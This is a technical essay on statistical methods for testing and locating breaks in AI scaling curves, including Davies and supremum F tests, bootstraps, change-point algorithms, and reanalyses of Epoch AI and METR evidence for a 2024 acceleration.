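The usual theory of testing assumes that every constant in the model has a true value under the null hypothesis, but the breakpoint has none. In the formula for a kink, a + m·x + k·max(0, x − t), setting k to zero removes t from the curve. Robert Davies analysed this problem in papers from 1977 and 1987. In *Interpretation of davies.test() in segmented package*, a reply to a user of his software, Muggeo (2012) writes that if the two slopes are equal, "the breakpoint does not exist". *Asymptotics for likelihood ratio tests of boundary points with singular information* (2026) points out that the roles can be reversed. If the null hypothesis instead puts t at the very end of the range, no data remain beyond it, so the size of the change has no true value.

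In practice, the analyst computes an F value for each split, keeps the largest, and compares it with a critical value meant for a single test. With five splits tested at the 5 per cent level, the chance of at least one false alarm would be 1 − 0.95⁵ = 23 per cent if the tests were independent. Because they share the same eight scores, the exact rate depends on how closely the F values move together, but it cannot exceed 5 × 5 = 25 per cent.

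The simplest remedy, the Bonferroni correction, follows from that ceiling. It multiplies the smallest p-value by the number of splits. For two-digit addition this gives 5 × 0.00004, or 0.0002, so the test still rejects a straight line for these scores after accounting for the search. But the previous section showed that a smooth logistic curve fits them well, so this result doesn't rule out a smooth curve.

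### The supremum F test

The Bonferroni correction is too conservative for a long series because neighbouring splits give almost the same F. Andrews (1993) derived the distribution of the largest F across all splits, called the supremum F, in *Tests for Parameter Instability and Structural Change With Unknown Change Point*. This distribution does not treat the splits as independent tests, but it holds only in the limit of many observations.

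Before searching for a break, the analyst has to exclude candidates near the ends of the data. *A Smoothed P-Value Test When There is a Nuisance Parameter* (2015) explains that without this trimming, the largest test statistic grows without bound even when there is no break. *Testing and Estimating Structural Breaks in Time Series and Panel Data* (2021) lets the user set the share to trim. A common choice is 15 per cent at each end.

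Searching for the break point raises the cutoff that the test statistic must exceed. Andrews (2003), a corrigendum to *Tests for Parameter Instability and Structural Change with Unknown Change Point*, gives corrected cutoffs on the scale of q times F. For a line whose two constants may both change, the 5 per cent cutoff is 5.97 if the break is fixed at the midpoint. It rises to 10.78 if the analyst searches the middle half of the data, 11.72 for the middle 70 per cent and 12.80 for the middle 90 per cent.

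These cutoffs do not work for eight models. The five splits in the table above cover the middle half, so the matching cutoff is 10.78, which is an F of 5.39. That is lower than 6.94, the exact cutoff for a single split chosen in advance. With four degrees of freedom left for the noise, even a single split chosen in advance gives an F above 5.39 by chance 7.3 per cent of the time. The cutoffs are in effect for a known noise level, and eight scores leave it very uncertain.

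Unequal noise is a problem in long series too. O'Reilly and Whelan (2005), in *Testing Parameter Stability*, found that tests using Andrews's cutoffs perform poorly when the error variance changes or the explanatory variables are highly persistent. They obtained better cutoffs from a "wild bootstrap", which simulates new data by giving each residual a random sign or multiplier, so that noisy observations stay noisy. *Efficient two-sample instrumental variable estimators with change points and near-weak identification* (2024) notes that no universal table of cutoffs exists when the data lack a certain uniformity, so the analyst must simulate the distribution. Test scores lack that uniformity because their item noise changes with accuracy.

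*Testing for multiple change-points in macroeconometrics* (2025) describes tests that average the F values instead of taking their maximum, with or without extra weight on the large ones. It also covers tests designed for parameters that drift smoothly, which respond to abrupt changes too. Similarly, the supremum F test can detect smooth drift, since Andrews showed that it has some power against every kind of parameter change. A significant result therefore means that one line does not describe the whole curve, and an S-shaped curve without any break would also produce that result.

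### The Davies test and Hansen's bootstrap

When the alternative is a kink, a neater correction exists. For every candidate t, the analyst can compute a statistic Z(t), the estimated change of slope at t divided by its standard error. As t slides along the scale axis, Z(t) traces a continuous curve. Its maximum exceeds some value M only if the curve starts above M or climbs through M somewhere. The probability of either event is at most the probability of starting above M plus the expected number of upward crossings. For large samples and a one-sided test, the 1987 paper turns this into

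p ≤ Φ(−M) + V·exp(−M²/2)/√(8π),

where Φ is the normal distribution function and V is the total distance that Z(t) moves up and down over the range searched. The more the curve wanders, the more chances it had to reach M, and the larger the correction. The argument needs a continuous Z(t), so it does not cover the Chow statistic, which changes abruptly from one split to the next.

*Hypothesis testing when a nuisance parameter is present only under the alternative* (Davies, 2002) extended the method to linear models whose noise level has to be estimated, such as those fitted to scaling curves. Muggeo's R package, segmented, implements it. According to R Documentation's *Testing for a change in the slope*, the function by default tests ten equally spaced places between the second and second-last observed values, then corrects the smallest p-value for having searched several places. The result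 is an upper bound on the p-value, so the test is slightly conservative. According to the same page, users with few observations should pass the function an ordinary linear model, because the version for generalized linear models relies on a large-sample approximation and gives p-values that are too small.

For two-digit addition, the best kink is at about 3.4 billion parameters and reduces the RSS from 1,851 to 401. If the analyst had chosen that location in advance, F would be 18 on 1 and 5 degrees of freedom, with a p-value of 0.008. To account for the search over locations, a small-sample bound based on the same crossing argument can be applied to the eight GPT-3 sizes. This raises the p-value to about 0.036, which is still below the 5 per cent threshold.

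A 1996 paper by Bruce Hansen simulates the distribution of the maximum instead of bounding it. His *Regression Kink with an Unknown Threshold* (2017) applies this approach to a line with one kink, with public debt and economic growth as the example. The analyst multiplies each residual by a random draw from a standard normal distribution and treats the products as new outcomes with no kink. The analyst then fits a line and the best kinked line to these outcomes, records F, and repeats the process many times. The p-value is the share of simulated F values that are at least as large as the observed one. The comparison is fair because every repetition includes the full search for the kink. However, the method needs enough residuals to represent the noise, and eight residuals from a curve with four constants are a poor sample.

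### A parametric bootstrap for scaling data

A benchmark score has one advantage over debt and growth figures, which is that part of its noise is known. The binomial formula gives the item noise, and repeated training runs can give the run noise. A parametric bootstrap uses this information and works for any smooth null, straight or curved:

1. Fit the smooth null to the observed scores. Call the fitted curve f₀(x).
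2. Fit the broken curve, searching over all permitted breakpoints. Record the gain in fit, G = n·ln(RSS₀/RSS₁), where RSS₀ now belongs to the smooth null and RSS₁ to the broken curve.
3. For each model size, draw a random run effect with standard deviation τ and add it to f₀(x). The sum is the simulated model's true accuracy. Adding the effect on the logit scale, ln(f/(1 − f)), keeps it between 0 and 100 per cent.
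4. Draw the number of correct answers out of N from a binomial distribution with that accuracy, and divide by N to get a simulated score.
5. Refit both curves to the simulated scores, with the same search as before, and record the simulated gain G*.
6. Repeat steps 3 to 5 B times. The p-value is (1 + the number of G* values at least as large as G)/(B + 1).

With B = 999 and a p-value near 0.05, the simulation error is about 0.7 percentage points. The broken curve, such as a logistic with an added jump, should include the smooth one as a special case. Otherwise a large gain may only mean that the two families have different shapes. If the analyst used the same scores to choose among several smooth nulls, steps 1 and 5 should both include that choice.

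The weak point is the run noise τ, which can't be estimated from GPT-3 because there is only one model per size. Even the logistic with a free floor misses the two-digit addition scores by far more than item noise can explain. A bootstrap that measured fit by deviance and set τ to zero would therefore reject the logistic almost every time, whether or not the curve has a break. Run noise of around 2 points would account for most of the discrepancy. Without repeated runs, the analyst can at least report the p-value for several values of τ, such as 0, 1, 2 and 4 points.

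### The same scores with a sigmoid as the null

A straight line cannot serve as the null model in this procedure. The line fitted to the two-digit addition scores gives the smallest model an accuracy of −18 per cent, and the analyst cannot simulate test answers from a negative accuracy. The null model has to be a curve that stays between 0 and 100 per cent, and the conclusion changes with the curve.

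If the eight scores lay exactly on the fitted logistic with ends at 0 and 100 per cent, a straight line would have an RSS of about 2,040 and the best kinked line about 350. The F for the kink would then be 24, which is larger than the 18 from the real scores. Data simulated from the logistic would give F values scattered around 24, so 18 would not be in the upper tail. An F of 18 is therefore unsurprising if the true curve is logistic, even though the Davies-type correction gave a p-value of 0.036 against a straight line.

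A more direct test adds a jump to the logistic on the logit scale:

ln(f/(1 − f)) = b(x − c) + d for x ≥ t, and b(x − c) for x < t.

The best jump reduces the RSS from 119 to about 45. For a place chosen in advance, F would be about 8.2 and the p-value about 0.035. Multiplying by the five permitted places gives 0.18, so there is no convincing evidence of a jump. (The F distribution is only approximate here because the curve is not linear in its constants. The bootstrap would replace it.)

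The fitted jump is also in an odd place, between 2.7 and 6.7 billion parameters rather than in the steep rise up to 13 billion, and it goes downwards. The logistic with a floor of zero passes below the small models' scores, and a downward jump lets the curve sit higher to the left of the jump without changing the steep rise. Giving the logistic a free floor instead reduces the RSS to 25 and takes one fewer constant than the jump, so the apparent break came from using the wrong floor.

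| Smooth null | Broken alternative | p-value for a chosen place | After allowing for the search |
|---|---|---|---|
| Straight line | Two separate lines | 0.00004 | at most 0.0002 |
| Straight line | Line with a kink | 0.008 | at most 0.036 |
| Logistic, ends 0 and 100 | Logistic with a jump | about 0.035 | at most about 0.18 |

All three rows use the same eight numbers. The correction for the search matters, but the choice of null matters more here, as the first and last rows differ by a factor of nearly a thousand.

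### Several breaks and change-point algorithms

A curve may have more than one break, for instance where a score leaves its floor and where it reaches its ceiling. Jushan Bai and Pierre Perron developed the standard tests for multiple breaks in 1998. One compares no breaks with a fixed number of breaks, s. The analyst fits every permitted division of the data into s + 1 segments, keeps the one with the largest F, and uses a cutoff that accounts for the larger search. Another test compares s breaks with s + 1, and the analyst can repeat it, adding breaks until the next one is not significant.

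Eight models are barely enough to test for more than one break. If each segment must have at least two models, there are six ways to place two breaks, and fitting a line to each of the three segments leaves two degrees of freedom for estimating the noise. With three breaks, each segment has exactly two models, so its line passes through both points, RSS₁ is zero, and F is undefined.

Change-point algorithms come from work on long sequences, such as sensor readings or genome measurements, where the main difficulty is the number of possible ways to divide the data. Binary segmentation finds the best single split, repeats the search within each part, and stops when the improvement falls below a penalty. It is fast but can miss a pair of changes that cancel out, such as a short rise followed by an equal fall. PELT, which Killick, Fearnhead and Eckley introduced in 2012, finds the division with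 the lowest total of misfit plus penalty. It avoids trying every division by discarding candidate split points that can no longer be part of the best one. For long sequences with regularly occurring changes, its running time grows in proportion to their length.

Bayesian change-point models combine the data with prior probabilities for the number, positions and sizes of the changes. They produce a posterior probability for each possible break and for no break at all. This is useful for short series because it expresses the uncertainty directly. But with eight scores, the priors strongly affect the result. For example, a very wide prior on the size of a jump gives any particular size a low probability, which favours the model without a jump.

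The most common versions of these algorithms assume that the expected value is constant between changes and that the noise is independent with equal variance. A scaling curve has a trend, which these versions approximate with a series of steps. For the two-digit addition scores, with an assumed noise standard deviation of 3 points and the usual BIC-style penalty of 2σ²·ln n, or 37, for each change, the best division has three jumps, after 1.3, 6.7 and 13 billion parameters. If the scores lay exactly on the smooth logistic from the previous example, the best division would also have three jumps, one in each of the last three gaps between model sizes.

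Versions that fit a sloping line within each segment avoid the staircase but need more points per segment. Most implementations also treat the data points as evenly spaced. They count the gap from 13 to 175 billion parameters the same as the gap from 760 million to 1.3 billion, although it is almost five times as wide on the logarithmic axis. A rise across the wide gap then looks more abrupt than it is. With only a handful of model sizes, checking every possible break is easy, so the speed of these algorithms brings no benefit.

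### A detector with a measured false alarm rate

Papers rarely report the false alarm rate of a method for finding breaks in AI capabilities, but *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho, Denain and colleagues, 2025) does. Its method looks for a kink, a sudden acceleration, in progress plotted against time rather than model scale. The statistical problem is the same as that of finding a kink in a scaling curve.

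Models soon reach the top of any single benchmark's scale, which leaves too short a record to test for a break, so Ho and colleagues combine many benchmarks. They assume that each model has one capability C, that each benchmark has one difficulty D and one slope α, and that the score is a logistic function of α(C − D). They fit this function to 1,324 scores of 179 language models on 38 benchmarks. On the resulting scale, the best available models improved by about 0.55 units per year.

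To test whether they could detect an acceleration, they simulated one. In their standard example, about 600 models appear between 2020 and 2030. Capabilities rise linearly until a breakpoint, such as the start of 2027, and then rise N times as fast, with normally distributed noise around the trend. The difficulties of 30 benchmarks rise at a constant pace. The researchers score each model on a random quarter of the benchmarks and keep only scores between 5 and 95 per cent. They then estimate the capabilities from the scores alone and fit a line with one kink to the frontier models, estimating the date of the kink as well. They report an acceleration if the slope after the kink is more than a set multiple of the slope before it.

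Ho and colleagues detected a doubling of the pace within two to three months when noise was moderate and all models sped up. Noise had the largest effect on detection time. Raising it from half to four times the baseline level made detection take 4.1 times as long on average. Detection was 27 per cent faster when all models accelerated than when only a quarter did. Whether the pace rose by a factor of two, four or eight made surprisingly little difference.

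They also ran the procedure on simulated data without any acceleration. It reported one anyway in 38 per cent of cases on average, and in 14 to 54 per cent depending on the noise and the length of the observation window. These rates are far above the conventional 5 per cent, in large part because the detection rule uses a ratio of two slopes and ignores the uncertainty in each. Soon after a candidate break, there are only a few models from which to estimate the new slope, so the estimate can easily double by chance. The search then picks the breakpoint where noise has changed the slope most. A supremum test would use a higher cutoff in both situations instead of a fixed ratio.

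A false alarm rate of 38 per cent limits how much evidence an alarm can provide. Even if the method never missed a real acceleration, an alarm would multiply the odds of one by only 1/0.38, or about 2.6. That would raise a 10 per cent probability of an acceleration to 23 per cent.

On the real data, the procedure placed a break in April 2024 (the figure caption gives March). The slope rose from 0.352 to 0.689 units per year, a factor of 1.95. This is just short of the threshold of two that Ho and colleagues had set, so by their own rule they did not detect an acceleration. When they included sparser data from before 2023, the factor was about 1.7 and the break moved to mid-2024. They point out that an independent measure, based on how long a task models can complete, accelerated by a similar factor in 2024. This agreement is better evidence of an acceleration than the detector's output alone,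 although both measures are largely based on the same frontier models.

Ho and colleagues call their method "fairly *ad hoc*" and recommend it only as a monitoring tool that flags possible accelerations for closer study. They suggest that methods from time-series analysis or sequential testing could be more specific. In a shorter summary on Epoch AI's website, they say they can "reliably detect" a twofold speed-up within two to three months, but they leave out the false alarm rate. They add that real accelerations might be more continuous than a single kink, which would call for different methods.

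Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up* later repeated the search on an extended version of the same index, using 17 models that each set a new record between December 2021 and December 2025. It tested 5,000 breakpoints between the 10th and 90th percentiles of the dates. The best was again in April 2024, with a slope 1.85 times as steep afterwards. The kinked line scores better than a straight one on both AIC (without the small-sample correction) and BIC, by 5.2 and 3.4 points.

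Those differences imply an F of about 10 for the kink and an ordinary p-value of about 0.007. If the search weakened the evidence as much as it did for two-digit addition, the corrected p-value would be about 0.03. This is only a rough guide, because each record-setting model must exceed the last, so the models are not independent draws around a trend.

Epoch AI also resampled the observed points with replacement to make 2,000 new data sets. The kinked line had the lower AIC in 90 per cent of them and the lower BIC in about 80 per cent. These percentages show how much the result depends on individual models, but they are not a false alarm rate, because a bend that arose by chance in the original data would reappear in most of the resampled sets. Estimating a false alarm rate requires data simulated from a curve without a break. That curve could be a straight line or smooth exponential growth,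 but Epoch AI tried exponential growth only in its later comparison of eight curves.

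## Confidence intervals for the location of a break

The fitted breakpoint t is an estimate of where the break is, and its likely error depends on whether the break is a kink or a jump. At a kink, t is the point where the two fitted lines meet, so every score that shifts one of the lines also shifts t a little. Only the models just below and just above t help to locate a jump.

### Kinks and Muggeo's method

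Paul Feder proved in 1975 that if a kink exists, the least-squares estimate of its location is approximately normal in large samples. The estimate's standard error is inversely proportional to the square root of the number of models, so halving it takes four times as many models.

The standard error is awkward to compute because the curve is not linear in t. A common shortcut is to try a grid of values, keep the best one and then treat it as known. Muggeo (2008), in *segmented*, warns that this can make the standard errors of the slopes too small, because they leave out the uncertainty in t. His own method, which dates from *Estimating regression models with unknown break-points* (2003), estimates the slopes and the breakpoint together. It starts from a guess t₀ and fits the ordinary linear regression

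a + m·x + k·max(0, x − t₀) − g·I(x > t₀),

where I(x > t₀) is 1 above the guess and 0 below it. The last term lets the two lines miss each other by a vertical gap g at t₀. If the lines really meet at t, then g is approximately k(t − t₀), which gives a better guess:

new t = t₀ + g/k.

The analyst repeats the regression with the new guess until g is close to zero. At that point the delta method, a standard approximation for the error of a ratio, gives

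SE(t) = SE(g)/|k|,

and the 95 per cent interval is t ± 1.96·SE(t).

In Muggeo's example, the risk that a baby is born with Down's syndrome starts to climb at an estimated maternal age of 31.1 years, with a standard error of 0.72, so the interval runs from 29.7 to 32.5. When he forces the line below the kink to be flat, the standard error falls to 0.55. The same restriction would suit a task on which small models all score at chance level. The iterative fit can alternate between two values or settle on a local optimum, so Muggeo suggests trying several starting guesses.

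Because the change of slope, k, is in the denominator, the interval widens without limit as k approaches zero. If SE(g) is 2 percentage points, a slope change of 40 points per decade gives a standard error of 0.05 decades for t, a change of 4 points gives 0.5 decades, and a change of 0.4 points gives 5 decades, which is wider than the whole GPT-3 series. The normal approximation also fails when the slope change is small, because k is an estimate and may be close to zero by chance. RDocumentation describes the interval as "reliable just for clear-cut kink relationships".

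An analyst can avoid the approximation by inverting a test. For each candidate value of t, they fit the best line with a kink at t and test whether its RSS is significantly larger than the smallest RSS over all t. The interval consists of every candidate that the test does not reject. If a straight line fits almost as well as the best kinked line, the test rejects nothing and the interval covers the whole axis, as it should when the data don't show a kink. *Interval estimation for the breakpoint in segmented regression* (Muggeo, 2017) proposes a third kind of interval, based on a smoothed version of the slope of the likelihood. In the paper's simulations, this interval performed somewhat better than those from the delta method and the likelihood ratio.

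For GPT-3's eight scores on two-digit addition, the two methods give very different intervals. The best-fitting kink is at 3.4 billion parameters, where the slope changes by about 51 points per decade. SE(g) is about 13 points, so SE(t) is 0.25 decades and the delta-method interval runs from 1.1 to 10.6 billion parameters. Inverting the F test gives a much wider interval, from just above 350 million parameters to 175 billion, which is nearly the whole series. The upper end is so high because any kink between the two largest models lets the second segment pass exactly through the largest one. The RSS is then 1,037, and the test rejects a kink location only if its RSS is above 1,175.

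### Jumps and the gap between two models

A step fits equally well anywhere between two neighbouring model sizes, so the data can at best identify the gap that contains the break. They do so more reliably when the height of the jump, d, is large relative to the noise, σ. If both levels are known, a model next to the jump appears to belong on the wrong side when noise moves its score more than d/2 towards the other level. With noise of 3 points, this happens 16 per cent of the time for a jump of 6 points and practically never for a jump of 40 points.

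In long series, a jump is easier to locate than a kink. The error in the estimated location shrinks in proportion to 1/n, because the gaps between observations shrink at that rate. But the estimate does not approach a normal distribution, because even in large samples its error depends on the positions and noise of the few observations closest to the jump. Seijo and Sen (2011), in *Change-point in stochastic design regression and the bootstrap*, point out that the limiting distribution depends on the whole distribution of the noise and the density of observations at the jump, which makes it impractical to use directly.

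The usual workaround, the ordinary bootstrap, fails for a jump. It resamples the observed points with replacement and re-estimates t each time. Each resample omits about 37 per cent of the points and repeats others, which is harmless for an average over the whole sample but distorts the few points next to the jump. More data does not help, because only a few points are ever that close to the jump.

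Seijo and Sen checked this with a variance calculation. If the bootstrap worked, the variance of the resampled estimate around the true breakpoint would be twice that of the original estimate. In their simulation it was more than eight times as large (64.0 against 7.6). They think it very likely that the bootstrap distribution does not converge to any limit, but they do not have a complete proof.

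They then compared several bootstraps on simulated steps with 50, 200 and 500 observations, using 1,000 samples for each setting. If a method works, its 95 per cent intervals should contain the true breakpoint 95 per cent of the time.

| Bootstrap | How it makes new data | Coverage of "95 per cent" intervals |
|---|---|---|
| Pairs | Redraws the observed points | 79 to 83 per cent |
| Residual | Keeps the positions, redraws the errors | 73 to 90 per cent |
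| m out of n | Redraws fewer points than observed | 83 to 91 per cent |
| Smoothed | Draws new positions from a smooth density, then adds redrawn errors | 93 to 96 per cent |

The smoothed bootstrap works because its new positions have a density near the jump, as the original positions do. The m-out-of-n bootstrap is also valid in the limit if m grows more slowly than n, but its intervals depend on m, and there is no satisfactory rule for choosing m.

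Neither the m-out-of-n bootstrap nor the smoothed bootstrap suits a short scaling curve. With eight models, the best-performing resample size that Seijo and Sen tried, n^(4/5) rounded up, gives only six draws. The smoothed bootstrap draws model sizes from an estimated density, but developers choose sizes deliberately, so it would simulate models at sizes that nobody trained.

### Inverting a likelihood ratio

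Test inversion works for jumps too, with a different cutoff. Bruce Hansen derived it in *Sample Splitting and Threshold Estimation* (2000). For each candidate t, the analyst computes

LR(t) = n·[RSS(t) − RSS_min]/RSS_min

and keeps every t for which LR(t) is at most 7.35. The cutoff comes from the formula −2·ln(1 − √0.95). It is nearly twice the usual 3.84, because moving the breakpoint past one model after another gives chance more opportunities to improve the fit. Hansen's derivation assumes many observations and a jump that is small compared with the noise. He also showed that for larger jumps with normal errors the interval remains valid but may be wider than necessary.

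For two-digit addition, the best-fitting step lies between 6.7 and 13 billion parameters, with an RSS of 1,061. A step between 13 and 175 billion has an RSS of 2,187, which gives LR = 8.5, and a step between 2.7 and 6.7 billion gives LR = 21. The 95 per cent interval therefore runs from 6.7 to 13 billion parameters. At 99 per cent the cutoff is 10.6, so the interval extends to 175 billion.

These intervals are easy to convert to training compute. Training takes about six FLOPs per parameter for each token, and OpenAI trained every GPT-3 model on 300 billion tokens.

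| Assumed break | Method | 95 per cent interval, parameters | Training compute, FLOPs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Jump | Likelihood ratio | 6.7 to 13 billion | 1.2 × 10^22 to 2.3 × 10^22 |
| Kink | Delta method | 1.1 to 10.6 billion | 2.0 × 10^21 to 1.9 × 10^22 |
| Kink | Inverted F test | 0.36 to 175 billion | 6 × 10^20 to 3.1 × 10^23 |

Only another model between 6.7 and 13 billion parameters could narrow the first interval; more test questions would not. It is the narrowest of the three only because a step changes at a single point, t, so its narrowness is not evidence for a step over the logistic, which fits these scores far better. The large-sample cutoffs are also rough with only eight models.

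### Intervals computed after choosing the broken curve

All of these calculations assume that the break exists. In practice, analysts usually compute an interval only after a test or criterion has favoured the broken curve, which makes the interval too narrow.

Reporting a kink only when it is statistically significant exaggerates the change of slope. Suppose the true change is twice its standard error, and the analyst reports a kink only if the estimate exceeds 1.96 standard errors. The estimate passes this threshold in about half of all data sets, and in those it averages 2.8 standard errors, which is 39 per cent above the true change. Since the standard error of the break's location t is SE(g)/|k|, where k is the estimated change of slope, overestimating k by this much makes the interval for t more than a quarter too narrow.

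The interval is also calculated on the assumption that a break exists. Epoch AI reports a Bayes factor of 5.7 in favour of a kink over a straight line in its capabilities index. With even prior odds, the probability of a kink is 85 per cent. If one loosely treats a 90 per cent confidence interval as a 90 per cent probability, the chance that the kink exists and lies inside the interval is about 77 per cent. Including smooth accelerating curves in the comparison would lower the figure further.

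An analyst can represent the uncertainty more honestly by choosing the curve again for every simulated data set. The analyst then reports how often the chosen curve had a break and how the break's location varied among the curves that had one.

### Dating the 2024 change of pace

The clearest real example is the apparent acceleration of AI progress in 2024, where the horizontal axis is again time and not model scale.

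Epoch AI estimates that the kink in its capabilities index occurred on 8 April 2024, with a 90 per cent interval from 17 March 2023 to 19 August 2024. The interval extends almost 13 months before the estimate but only about four months after it, partly because of a gap in the data. No model in the index beat the score of GPT-4, released on 14 March 2023, until Claude 3 Opus came out on 29 February 2024. Record scores therefore give no information about when a change took place within that gap, and the interval covers almost all of it.

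Epoch AI obtained the interval with an ordinary bootstrap, resampling the models, picking out the new record-holders and refitting the kinked line each time. The bootstrap failure that Seijo and Sen describe concerns jumps, so it does not automatically apply to a kink. But a resample can lose a record-holder and can never contain a better model than the real data, so the resampled frontier always lies on or below the observed one. The interval is therefore only approximate.

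Epoch AI also fitted a kinked line to the time horizons published by METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems. A model's time horizon is the length of task it completes half the time, measured by how long a skilled person needs. The fitted break was in October 2024, after which time horizons grew about 40 per cent faster.

The METR values that Epoch AI lists can be used to check how precisely that date is known. Fifteen of the models set a record for time horizon, from GPT-2 in 2019 to Claude Opus 4.5 in November 2025. A kinked line fitted to the logarithm of their time horizons fits best with a break in early October 2024 and is 1.43 times as steep afterwards, which agrees with Epoch AI's result. Inverting the F test gives a 90 per cent interval from about February 2024 to the end of April 2025. This interval excludes breaks in the last few months of data, because a kink just before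 the final model would fit that model perfectly. The interval includes April 2024, so the two measures do not contradict each other about the date.

The best date also depends on which models are in the series:

| METR models in the fit | Best break |
|---|---|
| All 15 record-holders | Early October 2024 |
| The same, with GPT-4o dated to its first release | Early August 2024, with early June almost as good |
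| Only the 13 record-holders from GPT-4 onwards | Early April and early August 2024, almost tied |

The second row concerns only GPT-4o. Epoch AI lists its 9-minute time horizon under the November 2024 version, when other models had already passed 9 minutes. It would have been a record in May 2024, when the first version came out. The third row leaves out GPT-2 and GPT-3, which determine the slope of the early trend. Without them, only two or three models lie before the break.

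Another reanalysis of METR's record-setting models put the break in February or March 2024. Its author removed a random fifth of the models several thousand times and refitted the line each time. The median break was in late April 2024 and the 95th percentile in mid-May, but the 5th percentile was at the very start of 2023. The upper end looks far too precise, because any two of the reduced data sets share most of their models and so their estimates vary less than they would with independent data. The standard correction for removing a fifth of a sample doubles the spread.

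The METR values have also changed. Epoch AI lists values from the original set of tasks, on which GPT-5 has a horizon of 137 minutes and Claude Opus 4.5 has a horizon of 289 minutes. METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (January 2026) gives 214 and 320 minutes, and METR then lowered some recent values in March 2026. Correcting an error in Epoch AI's fitting method, which had not optimised the two segments jointly, moved the break in the capabilities index by only one day.

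These break dates are too uncertain to identify a cause. Epoch AI notes that the acceleration roughly coincides with the rise of reasoning models, the first of which, OpenAI's o1-preview, came out on 12 September 2024. That release is well inside the interval for METR's data, but it came five months after the best estimate of the break date on the capabilities index and a few weeks after the end of that index's interval. The earlier date does not rule out reasoning models as the cause. If they brought a one-off rise in scores, as in the pair of lines that predicted best in Epoch AI's comparison of eight curves, a connected line has to start bending before the rise to reach the higher scores after it.

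### Three definitions of the location

Two analysts can disagree about where an ability emerges even on the same noiseless curve, because they define the point differently. Aoyama, Wilcox and Schneider (2025), in *Predicting the Emergence of Induction Heads in Language Model Pretraining*, list three definitions in use: the point where the slope is steepest, the first point where the score exceeds a threshold, and the first breakpoint of a piecewise linear fit. They use the last, with three segments for an initial plateau, a rapid rise and a final plateau.

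A smooth logistic curve shows how far apart the three can be. Take a slope of b = 4 and a midpoint at 10^10.5, or 32 billion parameters:

| Definition | Position on the curve | Parameters |
|---|---|---|
| Steepest slope | c | 32 billion |
| First score above 10 per cent | c − 2.2/b | 8.9 billion |
| First joint of the best three-segment line with flat ends | c − 2.6/b | 7.1 billion |

The definitions give locations that differ by a factor of 4.5, and this curve has no break. A confidence interval around any one of these points would not show the disagreement because it accounts only for noise. The distances between the points shrink as b grows, so the choice of definition matters little when the rise is nearly vertical.

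Aoyama and colleagues study when induction heads, parts of a network that continue repeated patterns, emerge during training. If word A was followed by B earlier in the text, an induction head makes B a more likely prediction when A next appears. They locate emergence by the number of training updates within one run, not by model size. For six training configurations, they repeated the run with three random seeds. The standard deviation of the emergence point ranged from 0.008 to 0.064 on a scale that matches base-10 logarithms of the number of updates, or roughly 2 to 16 per cent. The spacing of saved checkpoints limits precision, just as the spacing of model sizes does. Between 100 million and 1 billion training tokens, they saved a checkpoint only every 100 million.

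The location of the break also depends on the metric. Aoyama and colleagues tracked how strongly induction heads attend to the right word, how much the heads contribute to the prediction, the right word's rank among the model's predictions, and the model's accuracy. All four changed abruptly at about the same time, but accuracy rose slightly later. Accuracy counts only the top prediction, so it stays at zero while the right word rises from 50,257th to second. At the largest batch size, the average rank improved abruptly, but accuracy gave the false impression that the model never learned the task.

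Their estimates of what makes emergence happen earlier also depend on the metric. Doubling the batch size (the number of text sequences in each update) reduces the number of updates before emergence by 23 per cent when they measure attention and by 34 per cent when they measure accuracy.

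## How many models, training runs and test items a test needs

An analyst can reduce the error in a scaling curve by training models at more sizes, repeating the training runs at each size, or using more test items. Each of these reduces a different part of the error, so adding test items cannot make up for having too few training runs.

### Model sizes

Suppose n models are equally spaced along the scale axis, scores jump by d in the middle, and every score has an error with standard deviation s. Suppose also that the analyst knows s and where the jump would be. If the null hypothesis is a flat line, the estimated jump is the mean score of the n/2 larger models minus the mean score of the n/2 smaller ones. Each mean has variance 2s²/n, so the difference has variance 4s²/n and standard error 2s/√n.

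A two-sided test at the 5 per cent level reports a jump when the estimate exceeds 1.96 standard errors. For this to happen 80 per cent of the time, the true jump has to be 1.96 + 0.84 = 2.80 standard errors high. Setting d equal to 2.80 × 2s/√n gives

n ≈ 31(s/d)².

A straight-line null is harder to reject because a rising line already imitates much of a jump. Code the jump as a variable that is −1/2 below the breakpoint and +1/2 above it. This variable has a variance of 1/4, and a straight line accounts for 3/16 of it, which leaves 1/16. Only the remainder is evidence of a jump, so the number of models is four times as large:

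n ≈ 125(s/d)².

For a kink in the middle of the range, let g be the change in slope, in points per full range of the axis. Fitting a straight line leaves a variance of only 1/192 in the variable that represents the kink, so detecting it takes n ≈ 1,500(s/g)² models. If the kink adds e points by the end of the range, then g = 2e and detecting it takes about 377(s/e)² models, three times as many as a jump of e points.

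The table gives the smallest even number of models that reaches 80 per cent power when s is 3 points. The figures in brackets come from the formulas above. For a kink, the size of the change is the number of extra points gained by the end of the range.

| Size of the change | Jump, flat null | Jump, straight-line null | Kink, straight-line null |
|---|---|---|---|
| 40 points | 4 (0.2) | 6 (0.7) | 6 (2.1) |
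| 20 points | 4 (0.7) | 8 (2.8) | 10 (8.5) |
| 10 points | 6 (2.8) | 14 (11) | 36 (34) |
| 5 points | 14 (11) | 48 (45) | 136 (136) |

For short series, the formulas understate the smallest detectable jump because they treat the noise level as known. Fitting a line plus a jump to eight models leaves five degrees of freedom for estimating the noise. The cutoff for significance rises from 1.96 to 2.57 standard errors, and the estimated standard error is unreliable. The smallest jump that eight models can detect with 80 per cent power is then about 15 points, compared with 12 from the formula.

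If the jump's location is unknown, a test needs an even larger jump or more models to detect it. If the analyst tries all five permitted splits of eight models and applies the Bonferroni correction, a jump in the middle has to be about 22 points high to be detected. For a 10-point jump, the same correction raises the number of models needed from 14 to 28. A supremum F test or a parametric bootstrap would need somewhat fewer models.

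A sigmoid null can fit a jump even more closely than a line can. Suppose the null is a logistic curve with a free floor, ceiling, midpoint and slope, and the possible jump is at its midpoint. If the curve takes half the axis to rise from 10 to 90 per cent of the way from its floor to its ceiling, small adjustments to those four constants absorb 92 per cent of the variance of the jump variable, compared with 75 per cent for a line. In large samples the test then needs about 380(s/d)² models. If the rise takes a sixth of the axis, which is about half a decade on GPT-3's axis, the curve absorbs 97 per cent and the test needs about 1,000(s/d)² models. With noise s of 3 points and a jump d of 10 points, that is about 35 models for the gentler curve and more than 90 for the steeper one.

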